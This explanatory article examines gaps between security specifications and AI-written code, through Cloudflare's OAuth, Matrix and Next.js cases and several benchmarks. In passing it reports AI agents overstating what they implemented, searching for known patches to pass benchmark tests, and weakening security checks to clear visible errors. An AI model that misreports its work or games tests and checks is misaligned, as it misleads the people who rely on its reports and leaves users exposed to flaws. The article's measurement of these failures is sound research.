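# How faithfully AI coding tools implement security specifications

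## What does a security specification require, and how can code fall short of it?

AI coding tools use large language models to write software from descriptions in ordinary language. They produce a growing share of the code that people run, and some of that code handles security, such as deciding who may open a file or carrying out a protocol that keeps a conversation private. Such code has to block some actions as well as perform others. A *security specification* is the text, set of rules or model that states what a system must enforce against misuse. The *fidelity gap* is the difference between what the specification requires and what the program enforces. The main difficulty is that a program with a wide fidelity gap can still work very well for everybody who uses it as intended.

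### The forms a specification takes

The most familiar form of security specification is the standards document. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which standardises Internet protocols, publishes its standards as numbered documents called RFCs. *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (Bradner, 1997) defines the words many RFCs use to state requirements. MUST marks an absolute requirement, MUST NOT an absolute prohibition, and MAY something truly optional. SHOULD marks a requirement that an implementer may depart from for valid reasons in particular circumstances, after understanding and weighing the full implications. Code that lacks a SHOULD-level check is therefore not necessarily wrong, but it is wrong if nobody weighed the implications of leaving the check out, and the code alone rarely shows whether anyone did.

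Bradner warned that the security effects of skipping a requirement "may be very subtle". He asked specification authors to spell those effects out, since most implementers will have missed the discussions that produced the document. Twenty years later, Leiba (2017) clarified in *Ambiguity of Uppercase vs Lowercase in RFC 2119 Key Words* that the key words carry their defined meanings only in capitals. A sentence without any of them can still be binding, and a lot of binding text is written that way, so searching a standard for capitalized key words will not find all its requirements.

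Access rules, a second form, state who may do what to which object. In *ABSENTIA*, Duarte, Oke and colleagues (2026) write them as a relation, permitted(*u*, *r*), which is true when user *u* may act on resource *r*. *Authorization* is deciding whether that relation holds, after *authentication* has established who *u* is. Operating systems keep such rules in access control lists. MITRE's *CWE-862*, the entry on missing authorization in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, recommends a "default deny" policy for these lists, under which the system refuses whatever no rule allows. Some organisations write their rules in a dedicated language, such as Rego or Cedar, which a separate policy engine evaluates.

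A formal model is stricter still. It describes the system mathematically, so a tool can examine every run the model permits instead of a handful of examples, though the model covers only what the modeller put into it. For a cryptographic protocol, the model is often a state machine, which defines the states a party can be in and the transitions that each message triggers. *AutoTam* (2026) presents a language in which a designer describes each party this way, and each transition translates into a single rule of a model for Tamarin, a protocol analysis tool. Its designers chose this form partly because complicated state machines can cause implementation errors.

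Finally, the specification may be an existing program together with its tests. A company that has an AI tool write its own version of a known system, as Cloudflare has done, can ask for the same behaviour as the original. This specification is complete in the sense that the original program responds to every input, but its behaviour includes its flaws and doesn't show which refusals were intended. Tests can also add accidental requirements. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (Farinha, 2026) reports an example from BaxBench, a public collection of tasks in writing web back ends. A functional test used a five-character password, so a program that required at least eight characters failed it, although the task didn't require programs to accept short passwords.

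### Why a missing check does not show

In a hypothetical document-sharing service, the rule "only the owner may delete" contains two requirements, a permission and a prohibition. The permission requires that a user's request to delete a document succeed if the user owns it. The prohibition requires the service to refuse the request and leave the document in place if the user does not own it. If the service has 1,000 users, the permission applies to one of them for each document, and the prohibition applies to the other 999.

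Now suppose the delete function confirms that the user has logged in, finds the document and removes it, but never checks that the user owns it. The web page shows a delete button only beside a user's own documents, so Ben never sees one beside Ana's, and the service could run for years without a complaint. A *functional test*, which checks that the program does what it should for ordinary inputs, would delete a document as Ana, confirm that it is gone, and pass. Only a *negative test*, which sends a request as Ben to delete Ana's document and passes only if the request is refused, would expose the flaw, and somebody has to think of writing it.

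The prohibition is an *invariant*, a condition that must hold in every state and for every input. Successful deletions by owners, however many, are no evidence that it holds. It must hold even in *edge cases*, the rare or malformed situations for which the specification has a rule. For example, a careful specification covers what happens to a document whose owner has closed her account, but ordinary use may never test that rule.

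MITRE gives a similar example of a bulletin board that authenticates users correctly, rejecting anyone with a wrong password, but has no authorization check on private messages. A logged-in user can read any private message by naming it in a request, even if it was addressed to someone else.

Reading a function's code may not show whether an authorization check is missing. Duarte and colleagues compare this kind of flaw with injection, where untrusted input reaches a dangerous operation in a form that alters it. An analyst can describe injection once for a whole programming language, but whether authorization is missing depends on the application. Their example is a function that returns an invoice to any logged-in user who supplies its number. The same function would be correct in an application where all users share their invoices, or where another part of the code already confines users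 to their own. An analyst may therefore have to examine the whole application, and the applications that Duarte and colleagues studied had a median of 220 routes (the addresses at which a server accepts requests) and in one case 999. MITRE rates automated analysis of source code as of limited use here for related reasons. The tools have difficulty with custom authorization schemes, and a tool that reports every absent check will raise false alarms because some functions are open to everyone on purpose.

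### Four ways of falling short

An *omission* is a missing check, as in the delete function above. MITRE classes missing authorization as an omission and notes that it may arise when somebody adapts a single-user application for many users. A check that exists in the source but that no other code calls is also an omission. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026), security experts found such checks when they audited 120 failed attempts by six AI models working as coding agents.

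A check can also be present but too weak. Suppose the delete function checks whether the user can open the document, when it should check whether the user owns it. Strangers are refused, so a negative test that uses a stranger's account passes. But everyone Ana has shared the document with can delete it. Duarte and colleagues describe the general pattern as a check that enforces the wrong user, resource, role or scope. In the audit by Wu and colleagues, one model often reproduced well-known code from memory and occasionally replaced a strict check with a lenient one in the process.

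A check can be correct but in the wrong place. Hiding the delete button from Ben is a check of sorts, but it runs in his browser, which he controls. MITRE's *CWE-602*, the catalogue entry for this flaw, gives the example of a server that changes a user's address on request, assuming that the client program has already verified the password. The remedy is to repeat every client-side security check on the server. MITRE classes this flaw as one of commission, a faulty design, rather than omission. The two are hard to tell apart from the server alone, because in both cases the server has no check of its own. A count of "missing checks" therefore depends partly on how much of the system the counter looks at. Order also matters within a single function, since an ownership check that runs after the deletion cannot prevent it.

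Finally, one component can enforce a rule while another breaks it. Suppose the delete function correctly checks ownership on the server, but another function empties a folder whenever the folder's owner asks. If Ben's folder holds documents belonging to Ana, Ben can delete them by emptying the folder, even though a reviewer who reads either function alone sees sensible code. Duarte and colleagues built a separate stage into their detection system for such pairs. In their example, an upload function stores files under names the user chooses and another function serves stored files without checking them, and neither function alone gives a reviewer reason to report it.

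### What a coding agent does in a session

Early AI coding tools only completed a line or a function. A *coding agent* is a language model that uses tools to write, run and revise code over many steps. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agent works. A surrounding program, the harness, sends the model a prompt containing the user's request and a list of available tools. The model replies with either a message to the user or a request to run a tool, such as a command that lists files. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This cycle repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model replies with a message to the user and no tool request.

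Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides the same cycle into gathering context, taking action and verifying results. To fix failing tests, the agent might run the test suite, read the errors, find, read and edit the relevant files, and run the tests again. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, the session ends when the model judges that it has completed the task or needs more context from the user.

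Much of the information that guides the repairs comes from visible failures, such as compiler errors and failing tests. A missing ownership check causes no such failure unless someone has written a negative test for it. The model can also take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a session approaches that limit, the harness replaces the conversation with a summary, and Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early on may be lost. A security rule that a user mentions only once, at the start of a long job, could be lost this way. Anthropic advises users to keep lasting rules in a file that the agent loads at the start of every session.

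Wu and colleagues trace one session in which the model Kimi K3 had to rebuild a missing file of a Java application from a specification. The specification required the program to read each entry of an uploaded archive as YAML, a common data format. The agent read eleven files for context, wrote a 207-line class and compiled the project. It then wrote its own test with 27 checks, found and fixed a fault in its handling of corrupt archives, and expanded the test to 33 checks. Its code passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four hidden security tests, because it used the YAML parser's default mode, which let uploaded data determine which kinds of object the program creates. Two other models used the parser's restricted mode and passed every test. Wu and colleagues had deliberately left security out of the specification, so the agent did not disregard a written rule. The session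 shows that an agent can test its code extensively and still miss a security flaw.

Telling an agent to verify that its code behaves as intended does not necessarily make the code secure. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) reports an experiment in which Claude Code attempted 48 tasks five times each and was instructed to verify that its code compiled and behaved as specified. On six of the tasks, the code was insecure in all five attempts.

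### The two rates that studies report

Studies of AI-written code usually run functional tests and security tests on each program and combine the results in two ways. The *joint rate* is the share of all programs that pass both sets of tests. The *secure share of working programs* is the share of programs passing the functional tests that also pass the security tests.

In a hypothetical set of 100 programs, 60 pass the functional tests, and 15 of those 60 also pass the security tests. The joint rate is 15%, and the secure share of working programs is 15/60, or 25%. The joint rate equals the functional rate times the secure share (0.60 × 0.25 = 0.15). The other 45 working programs are the worrying ones, because a user who accepts whatever works will accept them.

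The share of programs that pass the security tests is misleading on its own because, as Wu and colleagues point out, a program that implements nothing passes them all. If 30 of the 40 broken programs in the invented example pass for this reason, the security-only rate is 45%, which would make the tool look considerably better than it is.

The two rates can rank tools differently. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave agents 186 feature requests from real open-source projects. With the same harness, Claude 4 Sonnet produced working code for 57.0% of the tasks and code that was both working and secure for 11.8%, while the figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro were 18.3% and 6.5%. Claude was well ahead on the joint rate, but only about 21% of its working solutions were secure, against about 35% of Gemini's. These shares cover different sets of tasks, and the model that solves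 fewer may be solving the easier ones. Zhao and colleagues therefore also compared the models on the tasks that all of them had solved, averaging over three harnesses. On those tasks, 30.4% of Gemini's solutions were secure, against 18.3% of Claude's.

The choice of rate matters less when nearly all the programs work. In one of Farinha's baseline runs, 26 of 28 programs worked and 17 of those were also secure, which is 61% of all the programs and 65% of the working ones. Zhao and colleagues use "SecPass" for the joint rate, but Wu and colleagues use it for the security-only rate, so SecPass figures from the two studies are not comparable.

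Both rates also use "secure" loosely, to mean that a program passed the benchmark's security tests. Each BaxBench task has between one and four of these tests. As Farinha argues, a test that finds no weakness is necessary but not sufficient evidence that a program meets its security requirements.

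## What was missing when Cloudflare used AI to implement three known systems?

Between March 2025 and February 2026, engineers at Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects other organisations' websites, published three programs for which AI models had written much or nearly all of the code. All three reimplement existing systems and run on Workers, Cloudflare's service for running code on its own network, but they follow different kinds of specification. A library for the authorization protocol OAuth follows a set of published standards, and a chat server follows the written specification of Matrix, an open messaging protocol. The third program, vinext, is a replacement for the web framework Next.js, and its specification was mostly the Next.js documentation and tests.

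Outsiders could examine these programs because the code was public, and some looked for flaws because AI had written it. AI-written code in companies' private systems doesn't get this scrutiny, and reviews that find no flaws are rarely reported. These cases can therefore show how a security requirement gets missed, but not how often that happens. They also aren't evidence that Cloudflare's engineers are less careful than others.

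### The OAuth library

OAuth lets somebody give one program limited access to an account held with another, without handing over a password. Suppose Ana wants a scheduling program called Planner to read her files in a storage service. In OAuth's terms Planner is the *client*, and the part of the storage service that grants access is the *authorization server*. The usual sequence, the authorization-code flow, has six steps:

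1. Planner registers with the authorization server before any user arrives. It receives an identifier and lists its *redirect addresses*, the web addresses to which the server may send users back.
2. Ana clicks "connect" in Planner. Planner sends her browser to the server's *authorize endpoint* with a request that contains Planner's identifier, the access it wants and one redirect address.
3. The server establishes who Ana is and asks her whether Planner may have this access.
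4. If she agrees, the server sends her browser to the redirect address with a short-lived *authorization code* attached.
5. Planner sends the code to the server's *token endpoint* and receives an *access token* in exchange.
6. Planner presents the token whenever it asks for Ana's files.

The request in step 2 reaches the server through Ana's browser, so someone other than Planner could have written it. If the server sent codes to any address given in a request, someone else could receive a code meant for Planner and use it to access Ana's files. The server must therefore check the address against the list that Planner registered, and refuse the request if it isn't there.

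Cloudflare's library implements the authorization server's side of this exchange. It is part of the company's tools for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which AI assistants use to connect to outside services and which requires OAuth 2.1, a draft revision of the standard. In the library's introductory README file, Cloudflare (2025) stated that Claude had largely written the library and that engineers had thoroughly reviewed the output. The lead engineer, Kenton Varda, insisted that it was not "vibe coded", meaning accepted from an AI without close reading. He said that security experts who already knew the relevant RFCs had checked every line against them.

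On 1 May 2025 Cloudflare disclosed that the library lacked one of the best-known checks in OAuth. A server should check the redirect address twice, during the authorization request and again when the client exchanges the code. The library did only the second check. OSV's *GHSA-4pc9-x2fx-p7vj* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, calls the first "the much more important check". By the time of the exchange, the server has already sent the code to the address, so refusing the exchange cannot keep the code private.

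The flaw, CVE-2025-4143, exposed only some users. The library leaves the consent page in step 3 to the application built on it, and an attack could succeed only if the application skipped that page for clients the user had already approved, as many applications do. The attacker also had to lure the user to a malicious website. The advisory rates the severity as medium, at 6.0 out of 10. OpenCVE (2025), which republishes official vulnerability records, shows an assessment from the day of disclosure that listed no exploitation.

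Version 0.0.5 of the library fixed the flaw. According to Miggo's *CVE-2025-4143*, a security vendor's analysis of the patch, the new check is in the function that reads the authorization request. The patch also added a negative test, which checks that the server rejects a request with an unregistered address. Such a test would have failed on every earlier version, so the earlier test suite can't have contained one.

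In his answer, printed in the advisory, Varda said he had known the rule and thought about it a lot while designing the library, but forgot to make sure that the check was in the code. In the words of the advisory, "he knew what he was doing but flubbed it". The standard was clear and the person in charge understood it, so confusion about the rule doesn't explain the missing check. The advisory leaves open whether he asked Claude for the check and didn't get it, or never asked.

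A line-by-line review of the code against the RFCs could miss this because it examines only the lines that exist. Going through the standard and looking for the code that carries out each requirement is much more likely to reveal the gap. Even then, a reviewer could still have missed it, because a search of the library for a redirect check would have found the one at the token endpoint. The mistake is not unique to AI, since researchers have found badly validated redirect addresses on OAuth servers that predate AI coding tools.

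Version 0.0.5 also fixed a second flaw, CVE-2025-4144, in the library's implementation of PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange). PKCE ties a code to the client that requested it. For each login, the client creates a random secret, sends a value derived from it in step 2, and reveals the secret itself in step 5. Someone who steals the code cannot use it without the secret. The library contained this check, but OSV's *GHSA-qgp8-v765-qxx9* (2025) reports that an attacker could make the server skip it. PKCE was an optional extension in OAuth 2.0, but the OAuth 2.1 draft that the library set out to follow requires it. Neither advisory credits a finder, and MITRE's *PKCE bypass via downgrade attack* (2025), the official record of the second flaw, lists its discovery as unknown.

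The review did catch other mistakes. The library encrypts the data attached to each grant of access so that only the holder of a valid token can read it. The project's commit history, which includes Varda's prompts, shows that Claude first derived the encryption key with the same hash function that produced the tokens' stored identifiers. Anyone who obtained the stored records could have decrypted the data. Varda noticed and had Claude change the derivation. This flaw took more expertise to recognise than the problem with the redirect check, but it was in a line of code that he could read.

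The README also records a deliberate departure from the standard. OAuth 2.1 requires that refresh tokens, which a client uses to obtain new access tokens, either be cryptographically bound to the client or work only once. Cloudflare's library lets two refresh tokens be valid at the same time, so that a client isn't permanently locked out if a network fault makes it miss the server's reply. Developers can read this reasoning and decide whether to accept the risk, which users of the library before May 2025 could not do for the redirect check.

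Ory, which sells competing identity software, criticized the library in *Cloudflare, please don't vibe code your own crypto*. Besides the two patched flaws, Ory objected that the library stores client secrets under a fast hash function, when a slow one would hinder guessing, and that a key used in the encryption scheme is in the public source code. Ory conceded that a fast hash might seem adequate for long random secrets. Its worry about the key is that someone who obtains a token can decrypt the data attached to it, but this is how the README describes the scheme, in which a valid token unlocks the data and the stored records alone do not. Both objections are arguments for a more cautious design, whereas the two patched flaws were failures to do what the library's chosen standard requires.

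Even a correct check of the redirect address solves only part of the problem, because any MCP client can register itself, including an attacker's, and its address would then pass the check. Cloudflare's *Securing MCP servers* therefore tells developers that their authorize page must ask the user whether this client may act for them. According to the README, a developer's API code needs no checks because the library has already verified the token. That is true of step 6 but not of the consent page, so a developer who read the claim more broadly could leave out a check that the library does not perform.

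### The Matrix server

Matrix has no central server. Each user has an account on a *homeserver*, and when people from several homeservers share a chat room, each server keeps its own copy of the room. This arrangement is called *federation*. The servers update their copies by exchanging signed records, called events, of every message, arrival, removal and change of settings.

Because no server is in charge, each one has to decide for itself whether to accept an event. Matrix's rules for this decision are called *event authorization*, and many of them depend on *power levels*, numbers that a room assigns to its members and to the actions they may take. For example, if a room requires level 50 to remove a member, and Ana has level 100 and Ben has level 0, every server should accept an event in which Ana removes Ben and reject one in which Ben removes Ana. Servers should reject Ben's event even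 if its signature is valid, because a signature only shows where an event came from (authentication), not whether Ben is allowed to remove Ana.

Events can also reach different servers in different orders. If Ana lowers Ben's power level on one server just as Ben changes the room's name on another, the servers' copies of the room conflict. An algorithm called state resolution then has to bring every server to the same result. Jacob, Becker and colleagues analysed this algorithm as a form of access control in *Matrix Decomposition* (2020). In the example, it controls access by settling which power level Ben had, and therefore whether his change stands. A homeserver that lacks event authorization or state resolution may still deliver messages, but it can't ensure that its copy of a room follows the room's rules.

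In January 2026, Cloudflare employee Nick Kuntz described a new Matrix homeserver for Workers in a post on the company's blog, *Building a serverless, post-quantum Matrix homeserver*. He wrote that the project had ported the protocol's core logic, including event authorization and state resolution. The project's README initially made a stronger claim, calling the server "production-grade", according to the technology news site The Stack.

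InfoQ's *Cloudflare's Matrix Homeserver Demo Sparks Debate over AI-Generated Code Claims* summarises a response that Matthew Hodgson, a co-founder of Matrix, published on the website of the foundation that maintains the protocol. He found that the code did not model rooms as replicated graphs of events, implement state resolution, check permissions or enforce power levels. He compared it to "a filesystem which ignores permissions". The code was therefore not yet a functional Matrix server, let alone one fit for production.

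The code contained evidence of the gap. Jade Ellis, a developer who had worked on her own Matrix homeserver, complained that it was "littered with" comments such as "TODO: Check authorisation", which programmers leave to mark unfinished work. *Cloudflare Matrix Homeserver* (2026), a blog post about the affair, reproduces her remarks. A text search of the source would have found several such comments, whereas the OAuth library gave its users no hint of its missing check. However, the README and Cloudflare's own blog post described the unfinished parts as done. InfoQ reports that Ellis also saw signs of AI output that nobody had thoroughly reviewed.

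About six hours after publication, Cloudflare added a note to the post saying that it described a proof of concept and a personal project. A surviving copy of the revised README, *Matrix Homeserver on Cloudflare Workers*, describes the server as an example prototype not endorsed for production and discloses help from Claude Code with Opus 4.5. These corrections changed the project's stated status but left the technical claims in place, and both documents still list event authorization and state resolution as implemented. Kuntz's corrected post is also inconsistent about what the project copied. It first names Synapse, a homeserver written in Python, as the starting point, but later refers to lessons from porting Tuwunel, a different homeserver. It also says the code is in TypeScript but prints samples in Rust.

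The author says the server did what he built it to do. The revised README gives its purpose as proving that people could exchange end-to-end encrypted messages over Workers, and lists three standard Matrix apps that worked with it. Those successes don't show whether the server enforced permissions. The README's long list of security features mostly covers other matters, such as password hashing, rate limits and verifying signatures on incoming events. End-to-end encryption keeps the server from reading Ana's messages, but it doesn't control whether Ben may remove her from the room.

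Hodgson was sympathetic to Kuntz. He wrote that someone who uses a language model to prototype an unfamiliar protocol may not know where to check whether "the agent is overstating the truth". Varda could judge most of Claude's output because he knew OAuth well, but a person new to Matrix has little to go by except the model's own summary and a working demonstration. In this case, both were misleading.

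### The Next.js replacement

Next.js is a widely used framework for building websites whose pages a server assembles, wholly or in part. It is developed by Vercel, which competes with Cloudflare in web hosting. In February 2026 Steve Faulkner, an engineering manager at Cloudflare, directed AI models to write a replacement called vinext that developers could deploy directly to Workers. Faulkner reported in *How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week* that the project took more than 800 sessions with a coding agent and cost about $1,100 in Claude fees.

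Faulkner thought the project suited AI because Next.js had extensive documentation and thousands of tests. The team ported tests directly from Next.js, which gave them "a specification we could verify against mechanically". For each task, the AI wrote an implementation and tests. Faulkner merged the code if the test suite passed; otherwise, the AI received the errors and tried again. Other AI agents reviewed the changes and responded to the review comments. By the time of the announcement, vinext had more than 1,700 tests of its components and 380 tests that ran it in a browser, and it covered 94% of the Next.js programming interface. Faulkner still had to correct the AI regularly when it confidently built something that did not match Next.js.

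Hacktron, a company that sells AI-driven security audits, ran its own tool on the code soon after the announcement. Hacktron's *vinext* (2026) reports 45 findings. A researcher discarded false positives and minor issues and validated 24 by hand. Four of these concern very different kinds of requirements.

A *cache* stores the answer to a request and reuses it when the same request comes again. vinext treated two requests as the same if their address, method and body matched, even if the headers that identify the user differed. If a site cached profile data, the first user's profile could be sent to later users who made the same request. Next.js prevents this by keeping any request that carries login credentials out of the shared cache. According to Hacktron, this rule grew out of incidents in production and is not in the API documentation, so an AI could not have learned it there.

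PentesterLab (2026), a company that sells security training, discussed this example. Its founder, Louis Nyffenegger, calls such rules "scars", meaning the odd conditions and strict defaults that mature software acquires each time somebody breaks it. A rewrite reproduces the visible features, and nobody notices the missing rules until they are needed. Nyffenegger relied on Hacktron's account of the cache rule, so his article does not confirm it independently. The requirement behind the rule is less obscure than the rule itself. A developer doesn't need a specification that mentions caching to know that one user's profile must not go to another, and the Internet standard for web caches has long restricted the reuse of responses to requests that carry credentials. A model might have inferred the rule from either of these, but the ported tests gave it no reason to.

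The most serious group of findings involves users whose requests arrive at the same moment. A web server usually handles many requests at once, switching to another while one waits for a database. It must keep each request's data, such as the cookie that identifies the user, separate from the rest. Node, the software that commonly runs such servers, provides isolated storage for this purpose. vinext used that storage in a way that Workers, the platform Cloudflare had built it for, does not support. Whenever the storage was unavailable, vinext fell back on a single object shared by all requests, and on Workers this happened with every request. One user's request could overwrite another's data during a pause, and the second user's page would then load with the first user's session. Hacktron reproduced the mix-up on a demonstration site. The tests had missed it because they sent one request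 at a time, and the fault appears only when requests overlap.

In the third example, two parts of the program interpret the same web address differently. Addresses can contain encoded characters, which the server has to decode. Next.js decodes an address once and uses the result at every stage. vinext had five separate entry points and decoded some addresses twice. Between the two decodings it ran the site's *middleware*, code that handles requests before they reach a page and often contains the login check. The middleware could therefore let an address through because it didn't match a protected page, and the second decoding would then turn it into the address of a protected page. Hacktron judged that the model wrote correct code at each layer. The missing requirement, that all layers use the same form of the address, didn't belong to any single layer.

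The fourth example is much plainer. In Next.js, middleware runs on every route unless the developer restricts it, so a single login check can protect a whole site. vinext's middleware skipped API routes, the addresses through which programs fetch data, by default. If a developer moved a site from Next.js to vinext, or just followed the Next.js documentation, the login check would not cover those routes, and the developer would get no warning. Nyffenegger's account of hidden rules does not fit this case, because middleware's default reach was part of the framework's public behaviour and the AI wrote a line of code that contradicted it. Evidently none of the roughly 2,000 tests checked that a login check in middleware covered an API route.

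Hacktron's tool rated four of the 24 findings critical, seven high, eight medium, and five low or informational. Hacktron warns that the tool often gets these ratings wrong, but stands by the critical ones. Many findings also share a cause, so there were fewer than 24 separate omissions. The four critical findings, for instance, all concern data leaking between requests and amount to far fewer than four omissions.

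Vercel's chief executive, posting as rauchg, announced that his company had found and privately disclosed seven vulnerabilities in vinext: two critical, two high, two medium and one low. Some were the same as Hacktron's, so the two counts cannot be added. Both companies had something to gain, since Hacktron was advertising its tool and Vercel was warning the public about a rival to its own product. Their motives are a reason to discount the rhetoric more than the findings, because Hacktron published the relevant code and anyone could check it.

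Hacktron reported its findings through three channels and published them without Cloudflare's permission. It received no acknowledgement on two of the channels but confirms that the issues were fixed in the public code. Cloudflare had already started patching after Vercel's reports.

In his announcement, Faulkner had called vinext experimental and urged caution for anyone considering it for production, because it was less than a week old and had not yet handled meaningful traffic at scale. He also called it a drop-in replacement for Next.js and reported that customers were already running it in production, including a team with a beta version of the US government site CIO.gov. Readers could learn from the warning that the software was new, but they would have had to test it to find out that a login check might stop covering half a site after the move.

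## How often does AI-written software lack a security property it needs?

In *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021), the first widely cited measurement, Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues had GitHub Copilot, an early code-completion tool, write 1,689 programs and judged about 40% of them vulnerable. They had chosen tasks in which a known type of flaw was possible, so the figure applies to risky code, not to code in general. The tasks were also tiny, averaging about 20 lines according to Wu and colleagues. Researchers have since tested larger features, web back ends and finished applications, though most still choose tasks in which a security flaw is possible.

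### Features added to real projects

The 186 feature requests that Zhao and colleagues gave to coding agents form a benchmark called SusVibes, and each is based on a mistake by human programmers. The researchers started with more than 20,000 code changes that had fixed known vulnerabilities in open-source software, and kept those from Python projects where the developers had changed the tests along with the code. For each fix, they took the version of the project just before it. One AI agent deleted the vulnerable feature, and another wrote a request that described what the feature should do but not the security problem. The agent under test then had to rebuild the feature, which took about 175 lines on average in a project of 236,000.

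The functional tests come from the vulnerable version of the project, and the security tests come from the fix. Zhao and colleagues kept a task only if the vulnerable version passed the functional tests and failed the security tests, and the fixed version passed both. They also read every security test and revised those that would have rejected a different but equally secure solution.

They tested twelve pairings of an agent framework with a model. Depending on the pairing, between 12.9% and 57.0% of the solutions worked, and between 3.8% and 12.9% both worked and were secure. One failure was in the function that checks passwords in Django, a popular web framework. A secure version takes about the same time whether or not the account has a usable password, because a difference would help an outsider work out which usernames exist. The agent's version returned immediately when there was no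 usable password. It passed the functional tests because it still gave the right answer every time.

These rates don't apply to everyday programming, because the benchmark was built from tasks that the human programmers' first version failed. They are also old, and Endor Labs, a company that sells a security tool for coding agents, has been running SusVibes tasks on newer models since February 2026. The figures below come from Endor Labs' public leaderboard, *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, and two posts of September 2026, *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) and *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (Compagna, 2026). The last column is calculated from the other two.

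| Model (agent) | Working | Working and secure | Secure share of working programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 (SWE-agent) | 55.3% | 7.8% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Cursor) | 84.9% | 11.2% | 13% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (Codex) | 67.6% | 20.1% | 30% |
| GPT-5.5 (Cursor) | 84.9% | 24.0% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Claude Code) | 73.7% | 32.4% | 44% |
| GPT-6 Astra (Codex) | 82.1% | 34.1% | 42% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Claude Code) | 87.2% | 37.4% | 43% |

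In the same agent, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 completed exactly the same share of tasks, but GPT-5.5 did so securely more than twice as often, so a model's ability to write working code doesn't determine how secure that code is. In March 2026, when its leading entry scored 17.3%, Endor Labs wrote in *Is AI Coding Safe?* that agents were not getting better at writing safe code. Its later figures show that they have improved, although even the best model in the table leaves the known flaw in more than half of its working solutions.

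Because the original fixes are public, an agent can pass by finding or remembering one. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecureVibe*, noticed that agents frequently searched online for the original patches, and blocked them. Endor Labs has a language model judge suspicious solutions and counts confirmed copying or recall as failure. This deduction changes the ranking. Before it, Opus 5 had a joint rate of 46.4% and Fable 5.1 had 41.3%. The lower figures are the better guide to new code, because a newly designed program has no earlier fix to remember, though a user might not mind getting a remembered fix. The lower figures still depend on the judge's decisions, and Compagna's second post gives Fable 5.1 a joint rate of 36.9% instead of 37.4%.

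SusVibes doesn't test what happens when nobody mentions security, because Zhao and colleagues included a general reminder to consider it and Endor Labs tells the agents to follow security best practices. Wu and colleagues built a benchmark whose requests describe only what the code should do. They turned 150 vulnerabilities into 450 tasks in seven programming languages by asking each model to write the same vulnerable part of a project as a function, as a complete file and as part of a whole source tree. The six models, which included Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, produced working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks, but code that was both working and secure for 16.4% to 25.1%.

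The joint rate varied widely by kind of flaw. Pooled over the six models, it was 34.3% for tasks that required memory safety, such as checking that data fits the space set aside for it. It was 18.3% for access control and 0.7% for tasks in which the program had to withhold sensitive information. Most of the researchers work for Alibaba, whose Qwen model was one of the six and also helped write the tests and specifications. Qwen finished in the middle of the field, so favouritism is unlikely. The choice of tasks matters more, because the researchers preferred vulnerabilities with long fixes in large projects.

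### Web back ends written from scratch

*BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) combines each of 28 scenarios for the server side of a web application with 14 development frameworks in six languages, for a total of 392 tasks. The model receives a formal description of the addresses the server must offer and an explanation in prose, but no existing project to learn from. In one scenario, the server is a calculator that evaluates expressions sent by users. The functional tests send it sums, and the security tests check that it rejects code disguised as a sum and calculations large enough to exhaust the machine.

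Security experts designed these attacks for each scenario, and a program runs them against the finished server. Other checks look inside the server for mistakes such as unencrypted passwords. The benchmark has three versions of the prompt: one doesn't mention security, one contains a general reminder about it, and one lists the weaknesses to avoid. According to the project's website, 62% of the best model's programs were broken or insecure, and on average about half of the programs that worked were insecure.

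The models behind those figures are now old. In September 2026, Wang and colleagues reported that GPT-5.6 Sol produced working servers for 57.9% of the BaxBench tasks, so its joint rate cannot be higher than that. Some programs may have failed because they were cautious, as happened with the functional test that rejected any program requiring passwords of at least eight characters. Wang and colleagues also report results for a smaller model, Qwen 3.5 35B, on AutoBaxBench, a larger set of tasks in the same style. It produced working servers for 33.7% of 420 tasks and servers that were also secure for 18.5%, so a little over half of its working servers were secure.

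### Applications already on the Internet

Benchmarks don't cover the applications people actually publish. Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, searched the code-hosting site GitHub for traces that two AI tools, Claude Code and Lovable, leave in a project's files, and found 74,800 projects. They discarded those that were very small, very large or poorly documented. They then kept only projects that an AI had started and in which at least 90% of both the recorded changes and the lines of code were attributed to AI. That left 9,041 applications, nearly all for the web, with a median of 8,254 lines and a median development time of about eight days. The researchers randomly selected 200 of the 984 web applications that were publicly accessible.

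Two AI auditors, each using two sets of security instructions, examined all 200 applications and produced 11,150 reports. Merging duplicates and dropping flaws that an AI had not introduced left 2,125 candidates. Another agent checked whether a user's input could reach each flaw and tried a harmless probe on the live site, which cut the list to 1,287. Two of the researchers then independently reviewed every remaining case and confirmed the 1,186 flaws that both judged exploitable. To check for missed flaws, two outside specialists reviewed 20 applications without seeing the reports and found nothing that the auditors had overlooked.

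Of the 200 applications, 182 (91%) had at least one confirmed flaw, with a median of six flaws among those 182. Deng and colleagues rated about two thirds of the flaws as high or critical severity. Broken access control, meaning missing or incomplete authorization checks, was the largest group, with 339 flaws (28.6% of the total). It affected 64% of the applications, and 261 of the 339 flaws were in server code. Authentication failures made up another 14.8% of the total.

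The researchers also read the code and its history to find how each flaw arose. In 658 cases, or 55.5%, the code broke a security rule that the user's request had not stated, such as storing passwords only in hashed form. In 110 cases, an agent had applied a protection in one place but not in others. One agent added an access check for a new group of routes and left 11 older ones open. In another 100 cases, an agent had weakened a check to remove a visible error. A further 50 were temporary gaps that nobody closed, like the unfinished authorization checks in Cloudflare's Matrix server. One log-in function had a note to add password verification later, and the application went online without it.

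The 90% threshold selects software that people did very little work on themselves, so the result is weak evidence about code that specialists later review, as Cloudflare's engineers did with the OAuth library. All the applications are also open source and come from users of two tools. The result is still strong evidence about software of this kind, because people confirmed every flaw counted in the 91%.

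### A vendor's series and a public count

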